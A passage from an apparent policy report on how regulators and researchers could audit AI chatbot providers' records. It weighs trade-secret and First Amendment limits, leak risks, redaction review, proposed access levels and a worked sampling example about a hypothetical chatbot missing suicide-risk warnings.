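| Legal liability | Very weak, because finding breaches is the regulator's job | Weak | Weak, except for legal advice |

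### Can the US government take a secret?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides so that it could sell them, and it objected to the agency's disclosing that data or using it to assess competitors' products. The answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

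| Date of submission | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could disclose the data | No |
| Between the two dates | The EPA could not disclose data that a company had marked as a trade secret | Yes, in some conditions |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

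The Court reasoned that a company that knows the rules and still submits its data in return for permission to sell has little ground to object when the government follows those rules. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data, from before 1972. She thought publishing it would be a taking, but wanted a lower court to look further into what Monsanto had expected about the EPA's internal use of it.

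*Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002) reached the opposite result. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could benefit public health. A federal appeals court in Boston struck the requirement down as a taking. The lead opinion rejected the idea that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a benefit the companies had received in exchange for their recipes.

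The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since taken a view closer to *Monsanto*. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerns an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain price increases to the state. Oregon must keep their trade secrets confidential unless the public interest requires disclosure. The court held that access to a highly regulated market is a benefit, and that a company that values its secrets more than that access can sell elsewhere.

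The drug industry's trade association has asked the Supreme Court to reverse this ruling. Its petition (PhRMA, 2026) overstates the decision by saying it means drug companies can never claim that a disclosure is a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the whole law because some disclosures might be constitutional, and said the constitutionality of each disclosure depends on its facts. In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). A California judge has rejected a similar claim by pharmacies that must disclose who makes their ingredients (Robertson, 2026, *New California compounding pharmacy rules pass early trade secret test*).

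An AI company could argue that these rulings don't apply well to it. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the long history of drug regulation, which goes back to 1906, whereas most AI disclosure laws are only a year or two old. This argument is stronger for old records. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law passed, which could help xAI. The argument is weaker for new records because a company that trains a model today knows the law exists.

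In all three disputes, the companies objected to what the government might do with their secrets once it had them, mainly publish them. That makes confidential inspection much easier to defend than publication. It also means lawmakers should decide what the public will see before the government collects anything. For instance, California's SB 1119 promises to keep audit reports confidential. If the state later published trade secrets from those reports, its position would resemble the EPA's between 1972 and 1978.

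### Can the government make a company speak?

A law that requires a company to publish information also regulates its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

| Standard | What the law must satisfy | How laws fare |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | They rarely survive |
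| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Some survive |
| *Zauderer*, for some required commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and reasonably relates to a substantial interest | Most survive |

A company therefore tries to show that the required statement is controversial or has little to do with selling anything. This has worked against California several times, including in two cases about online services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) reversed a ruling that had let the state enforce a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation, including how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online businesses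 report how their services might harm children.

The Ninth Circuit later said in the Oregon case that both laws failed because they forced companies to give opinions on fraught political issues. An order to produce the log of Tern's Run 14 is different, because the log already exists and the provider doesn't have to express any view about it. SB 1119's risk assessments are more open to this challenge, since an operator has to judge how its chatbot might harm children. The state could reply that the operator is assessing its own product and not other people's posts, but a court might not accept that distinction.

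The Oregon decision also suggests that a disclosure law is safer if companies report to the state and the state publishes the information itself. The court thought it would be strange to treat a report to a regulator more strictly than a compulsory statement in an advertisement, and noted that courts had preferred state publication in earlier rulings. This approach helps with the speech problem because companies remain free to say what they like to their customers, although publishing a trade secret could still be a taking.

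### xAI's case against California

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The law lists twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover, including the sources of its datasets, the number of data points (in general ranges) and whether they contain personal information. In its motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models.

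On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law while the case continues. He found the trade secret claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. He concluded that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because people can use the summaries to compare AI models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on this point.

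Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups supports California in a brief. S.T.O.P.'s page about the brief, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), says xAI has identified no concrete burden and has complied without apparent harm.

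Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeal could undo disclosure laws well beyond this one. Laws that make companies publish statements, such as the safety frameworks under SB 53, are most at risk. A broad ruling for xAI might leave confidential audits in place, so a state could still inspect companies but lose much of its power to inform the public.

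### What if the inspector leaks?

The companies' strongest argument is that nobody can take back a leaked secret. A regulator that keeps every promise can still be hacked. In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, and documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine later appeared online. In 2025, the US agency that supervises national banks disclosed that intruders had read staff emails containing sensitive information about the banks' finances. Evaluators are targets too. METR, for example, had an access key stolen. An AI regulator that held the filter specifications of a dozen companies would be a more tempting target than any one of them.

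The risk of records leaking from a regulator is serious, and a legal duty of confidence does not remove it. But records are not perfectly safe at the company either, as the lawsuits against former employees suggest. Regulators can also hold many secrets without publishing them. Drug companies have filed thousands of claimed trade secrets with Oregon under its 2018 law, and the state had not published any of them by the time of the 2025 ruling. This is good evidence that officials can keep secrets, but it doesn't show that the secrets are safe from hackers. A fair comparison would need the rates of leaks from both regulators and companies, and neither side has produced one.

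Governments still inspect medicines and banks after these break-ins, because the alternative is to trust a company's own account of its drug or its loans. The sensible response is for inspectors to keep less information. If the auditor reads Tern's filter specification on the provider's computers and takes away only notes and conclusions, a hacker who breaks into the regulator's systems will find much less.

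### Matching access to the record

Gomez and colleagues sort company information into four types and recommend a form of access for each. The examples from Tern are added here:

| Type of information | Tern's records | Sensitivity | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, safety policies | Low to medium | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Crisis protocol, testing methods | Medium | Ordinary access with a non-disclosure agreement, and limits on handling documents |
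| Operational | Interviews with staff, incident reports | Medium to high | Controlled access, interview rules, supervised review of messages |
| Technical | Model weights, test results, system logs | High | A clean room, access by role, limits on time and queries, monitored sessions |

A "clean room" here is a secure processing environment for the provider's secrets. It also blocks external drives and screenshots. Gomez and colleagues suggest a secure room at the developer's headquarters for the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys for model weights. They cite the "clean teams" that handle competitors' confidential data in antitrust cases, and protections for the algorithms of high-frequency trading firms.

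The table needs some adjustment for outside audits, because Gomez and colleagues wrote it for internal auditors, who report to the company's board. For example, a regulator should not let a provider read the logs of the regulator's searches, so a neutral operator might have to keep them. The sensitivity ratings also reflect danger to the company and the public, but chat logs need protection for users as well.

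Limits on time and queries make it harder to copy a model or a large dataset. Apollo Research worked under both when OpenAI let it read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. But the limits can also make an auditor's sample too small. Suppose Tern's auditor needs 60,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a missed warning, and the provider allows 1,000 a day for 30 days. The auditor would see only 30,000, and the chance would fall to 78%. The auditor should therefore work out the sample size first, then set limits that allow it.

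A provider cannot solve the problem of commercial secrecy by releasing only its less sensitive records. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written risk registers and incident procedures but left known weaknesses unrepaired until hackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who saw only the written policies might have approved them. When a company cannot safely provide the technical records, they say, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

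Confidentiality duties also need penalties. A US federal official who reveals a trade secret without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their job. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, also limits access to its confidential files by role and purpose, so an examiner does not automatically see everything. The EU's July regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who breaches confidentiality, but dismissal may not deter someone who is about to join a competitor.

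### Who checks the redactions?

When an audit report is ready, the provider will usually want to remove parts of it before publication. A written reason for each removal makes the provider choose between competition, security and privacy, and makes it harder to hide an embarrassing sentence among the real secrets. A public version of Tern's entry might read:

"Run 14, 3 March. Added [NUMBER: competition] dialogues with model answers by clinicians. Raised the weight on user satisfaction from [NUMBER: competition] to [NUMBER: competition]. Long-chat safety score fell two points. Product lead approved."

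A competitor would learn little that it could copy, and the public would learn what the company knew.

European drug regulation already requires companies to justify withholding information as commercially confidential. Under the European Medicines Agency's policy on publishing clinical reports, a company proposes redactions and gives its reasons, and the agency decides. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the idea that such reports are confidential by default and required companies to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm them.

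AI law mostly lets the company decide first what to withhold. SB 1119 requires an operator to give a reason for redacting a report to the Attorney General, but the operator chooses what to remove. By contrast, a provider that invokes trade secrets under Article 40(5) of the Digital Services Act has to persuade the national coordinator. Voluntary evaluations have no such reviewer, so METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, but it could not ask anyone to overrule the company.

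A neutral reviewer could start with a random sample of the redactions. If a tenth of the redactions in a long report were unjustified, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer could then examine the rest. The reviewer could also replace an exact figure with a range, or set a date for its release. A threshold of 0.80 is no longer useful to an attacker once the provider has replaced the filter, so the public could then safely learn that it was too high.

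## What access have researchers, companies and privacy groups proposed?

Most published proposals would give outsiders access to a provider's models and internal documents. Hardly any call for outsiders to read users' conversations, and a model bill from American consumer and privacy groups would probably stop a provider from sharing those conversations with researchers.

### The 2024 reports

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, August 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of them shared information about how people used their models. The companies also chose which outsiders could study their models before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers for GPT-4 had favoured English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK.

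Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body, funded by public or industry money, to select researchers and arrange their access. They thought a legal mandate might be necessary, and pointed to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act as a model. They wanted strict privacy controls on usage data, and wanted some of it collected directly from users so that researchers could check the companies' figures.

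In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Washington civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) focuses on chat logs. After researchers found chatbots giving wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. Nicholas points out that nobody could judge this decision without knowing how many people used Gemini to ask about elections. The decision might have protected voters from errors or made it harder for them to learn about the election.

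Nicholas proposed that users donate their chats, and that companies publish statistics on high-risk uses and try giving researchers direct access. Nicholas had the most doubts about direct access, because existing techniques might not protect privacy well enough.

All three ideas have since made some progress. Researchers have studied donated ChatGPT histories, OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and Anthropic has analysed its logs to answer outside researchers' questions. Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But the companies still choose their outside evaluators, and their bug bounties protect far fewer researchers than the safe harbour that Harrington and Vermeulen supported.

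### Levels of access for auditors

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company and state how much confidence their findings deserve. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
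| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, training data and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections as well | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

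They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-1 auditor could probably discover that Tern does badly in long conversations. To learn that a manager saw the score fall and approved Run 14 anyway, an auditor would need AAL-2 and a sample that included that run.

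Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the facilitation of self-harm, but their long list of access types doesn't include users' conversations. The nearest entries are system logs, monitoring dashboards and users' complaints. The list isn't meant to be complete, so an auditor could still ask for chats, but a reluctant provider could reply that even the most ambitious audit proposal doesn't mention them. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates, and some of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

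Charnock and colleagues address a narrower problem. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means. For tests of dangerous capabilities, they suggest three levels:

- **AL1** gives black-box access, including to versions without safety training, plus the system prompt and a description of the safeguards. The evaluator gets at least 20 working days.
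- **AL2** adds the probabilities of possible next words, the freedom to fine-tune the model, and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests.
- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal test reports, details of the training data and the exact thresholds of safety filters.

An evaluator would see Tern's system prompt at AL1 but its 0.80 threshold only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. The similar names AL2 and AAL-2 could cause trouble in a contract, because only AAL-2 includes interviews and decision records.

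### The attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked for outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish the results without the company's approval. They asked companies that found a harmful pattern to publish the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning and tests. A month earlier, Georgetown Law (2025) had also proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosures.

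The request about fine-tuning would have been useful in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI named the new reward signal but not its weight. The attorneys general did not ask for chat logs, but they did ask companies to notify users exposed to harmful replies, which a company could hardly do without searching users' chats.

The letter warned that inadequate safeguards might break existing laws, but it was not an order. It gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. California, where most of the companies have their offices, is not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, but it has since passed its own audit law for companion chatbots.

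### The privacy groups' bill

Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, drafted a law for states to adopt. They work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's group Fairplay. Their bill has these rules on chat logs:

- A provider may not sell logs or use them to target advertising.
- It may train models on an adult's chats only with clear, separate consent, and never on those of someone it knows, or should know, is under 18.
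- It may not keep logs for more than 10 years unless the law requires it.
- Users can download their own logs in a format that people and computers can read.
- A government body can compel a provider to hand over logs only with a wiretap warrant.

American courts issue wiretap warrants for investigating crimes. A regulator that wanted to know how often Tern fails to detect suicidal users would not normally be investigating a crime, so it could not demand the chats. The bill makes no exception even for the attorney general who would enforce it.

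Researchers would have a different problem, because the bill defines selling to include "making available such data" to a third party. Read literally, the bill would treat Tern's provider as selling its chats even if it gave them to the Lisbon team for free. Removing names wouldn't help, because the definition covers whatever a user typed. An exception for firms that process data on the provider's behalf might cover an auditor the provider had hired, but not an independent researcher. The drafters may have been thinking of data brokers rather than universities, and a short exception for accredited research would solve the problem.

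In return, the bill would require the provider each month to test its chatbot for risks, using measures the state chooses, and to publish the information the state requires. A state could make Tern's provider count warnings that scored below 0.80, which its March report left out. But the provider would still do the counting, and nobody outside could check the count against the chats.

### What companies have accepted

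OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed outsiders more access to their models than to their users' chats. Charnock and colleagues report that both have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as scores and known weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

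Both companies also invited embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, subject to redactions. They have offered much less access to users' chats, mainly summaries, counts and search results. The business groups that objected to California's SB 1119 opposed letting state officials share even audit reports outside government.

| Proposal or practice | What it would open | Who gets access | Publication | Who pays |
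|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and Vermeulen | Models, documents and usage data, under privacy controls | Researchers chosen by an independent body | Rules to be agreed | Government or industry |
| Nicholas | Donated chats and usage statistics; trials of direct access | Vetted researchers | No company veto | Companies and universities both invest |
| Brundage and colleagues | Models, records and staff, depending on the level | Accredited auditors | Public summary or redacted report | Undecided |
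| Charnock and colleagues | Models and technical information | Outside evaluators | Not covered | Not covered |
| Attorneys General | Models before release; audits; changes to training | Auditors, regulators, academics and civil society | Testers need no approval | Not stated |
| Winters and colleagues | A user's own chats; monthly safety information | Users and the public | The state sets the contents | The provider does the work |
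| OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Models and internal research; summaries of chats | People the company invites | Subject to redaction | Varies |

### Individual chats or aggregates?

The case for sharing only aggregate data is that someone who told Tern about a brother in rehab did not expect a stranger to read it. Nicholas adds that a chat may not mean much without its context. A request for help writing an email about an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone whose friend owes them money, and a reader might not be able to tell which from the chat.

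But aggregate figures carry over any mistakes made by the program that produced them, as Tern's 97% crisis-line rate did, so someone independent has to read at least some of the chats.

Trained readers under a duty of confidence, rather than the researchers themselves, could label each chat "warning" or "no warning" and pass on only the labels. The Lisbon team could then compare Portuguese with English without seeing any messages. However, it couldn't examine doubtful cases itself, which matters because even the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI often disagreed. Having two people read each chat, and reporting how often they differed, would help.

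### Who should choose the researchers, and who should pay?

A company that picks its own evaluators can move quickly and keep out people it doesn't trust with its secrets. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that asking for a research plan is a valid way to screen applicants, but warn that it also lets a company turn down legitimate work that doesn't suit its priorities. For example, a provider is unlikely to favour a team that hopes to show that Tern misses a fifth of all warnings. Harrington and Vermeulen cite earlier research that found a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programme, which did not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

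Public accreditation avoids this conflict of interest but can be very slow, as applicants under the Digital Services Act have found. EU applicants have to show both that they are trustworthy and that their project justifies access to the data. A public body could instead accredit researchers for several years and then assess only their new projects. Harrington and Vermeulen also describe a proposal to give several organisations their own access keys, so that no single gatekeeper could shut out a critic. Each organisation would admit researchers from its network and be responsible for any misuse.

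Brundage and colleagues want the evaluation field to run an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. They base the proposal on the board that the US created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. They think politically motivated investigations are less likely with private auditors than with direct government audits.

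They also warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may approve its claims without proper scrutiny. They list insurers, regulators' funds and an industry levy as other ways audits could be paid for, but don't choose one. Insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately, but mainly the risk of claims they would have to pay, so they might overlook the risk of Tern failing hundreds of people who never sue.

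A levy would spread the cost more fairly. Suppose ten large providers have a combined revenue of $50 billion a year. A levy of 0.02% would raise $10 million, enough for ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. A companion app with $2 million in revenue would pay $400 at the same rate, whereas paying for its own AAL-1 audit would cost at least $300,000. Whoever distributes the money would still need to be independent of the companies that pay it.

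### Should findings need approval?

The attorneys general and Nicholas both reject a company veto. Nicholas also opposes non-disclosure agreements that cover a researcher's findings, and wants peer reviewers to see the underlying data under safeguards. Brundage and colleagues allow more secrecy. The company's board would get the full report, and regulators would in some cases. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

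These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the attorneys general were writing about outsiders who test a system. Someone who has seen only Tern's replies has few secrets to reveal, but an auditor who has read the filter specification has many. The company can therefore reasonably ask to check the auditor's report for secrets, though not to approve its conclusions.

Even if a company can only check an auditor's findings for secrets, it can effectively block publication by taking a year to do so. A fixed review period, such as 30 days, would prevent that. The company could use the time to correct factual errors, and the auditor could publish any objections it rejected alongside the finding.

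### Who must supply the logs?

Suppose another company builds a tutoring app on Tern's model, and the teacher sends her message there. Tern is the **developer** because it made the model, and the other company is the **deployer** because it runs the app. The same company develops and deploys ChatGPT, but many chatbots involve two companies.

Nicholas proposes getting chat logs from the company that runs the chatbot. Monitoring at the service that hosts the model raises greater privacy concerns, and it may be impossible to monitor a model that anyone can download. Winters and colleagues define a "chatbot provider" as anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", which could cover both the chatbot company and the hosting service. But they define the underlying model separately, so a developer that supplied only the model could argue that it had not created the chatbot.

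Asking the developer has practical advantages. It may serve thousands of apps, so it could notice a failure that each deployer sees only once, and it probably has more staff to handle a request. But it would have to store and search its customers' conversations, including some it has agreed not to keep. It might also be unable to tell whether the app showed a crisis line or which chats came from the same person.

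Explaining the teacher's case would require records from both companies. The deployer's log shows that she wasn't referred to a crisis line, and its guardrail specification might show that the deployer never installed a self-harm filter. Only the developer's fine-tuning records could show whether training had made the model worse at detecting distress.

The fairest division is for each company to supply the records it creates. The deployer would provide the chats, its system prompt and its filter settings, while the developer would provide the model documentation, the fine-tuning records and the exact version it was running at the time of the chats. Their contract should require both to keep a shared reference number for each exchange, or the auditor may be unable to match the two sets of records. The contract should also record whether the deployer uses a special version of the model, because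 Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a flagship product can miss a riskier version made for one customer.

### A request for Tern's records

Suppose an auditor asks: "In March, how often did Tern fail to show a crisis line to people with signs of suicidal thinking, and did the provider have any warning of the problem?" The request might look like this:

| Record | Least intrusive useful form | Who sees it | What the public learns |
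|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail specification | The crisis rules and threshold in force in March, read at the provider's office | Auditor | Whether the threshold was too high; the number itself once the provider has replaced it |
| Fine-tuning records | The entry for Run 14, without the training dialogues | Auditor | That a safety score fell and a manager approved the model |
| Model documentation | Self-harm test results and scoring rules, with a sample of tests run again | Auditor | Results for short and long conversations |
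| Chat scores | The number of conversations in each score range, and how many showed a crisis line | Auditor | Totals |
| Chat text | 4,055 conversations without names or account codes, in a secure environment | Two readers with clinical training | The estimated failure rate, without quotations |

Reading March's chats at random, the auditor would need about 24,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one missed warning. Sorting conversations by their highest self-harm score makes a much smaller sample useful:

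| Highest score | Conversations in March | Read | Missed warnings found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 1,840 | The 55 with no crisis line | 55 | 55 |
| 0.50 to 0.79 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| 0.20 to 0.49 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 60 |
| Below 0.20 | Over 4 million | 1,000 | 0 | Unknown |

In the second row, the readers saw one in eight conversations, so the auditor multiplies the 50 missed warnings by eight. The first three rows add up to 515 missed warnings. If all 1,840 conversations above the threshold were genuine warnings, 515 out of 2,300 were missed, or 22%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for these three groups is probably between 18% and 26%. At two minutes per chat, each reader would need about three and a half weeks.

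The last row shows no warnings in 1,000 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 12,000 missed warnings in four million conversations. The public report should therefore say that the 22% applies only to conversations that scored at least 0.20.

The request also has to cover what happens if a reader thinks someone is still in danger. The readers can't identify the user, so they would pass the conversation's number to the provider, which holds the key that links it to the user and could contact them.

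An AAL-2 audit could supply everything here except perhaps the chats. Under the People-First bill, an auditor hired by the provider could probably read the chats, but a regulator would need a wiretap warrant and the Lisbon team would need each user's consent. The provider could forward the team's request to all 4,055 users, but those who had been in the most danger might be least likely to answer.
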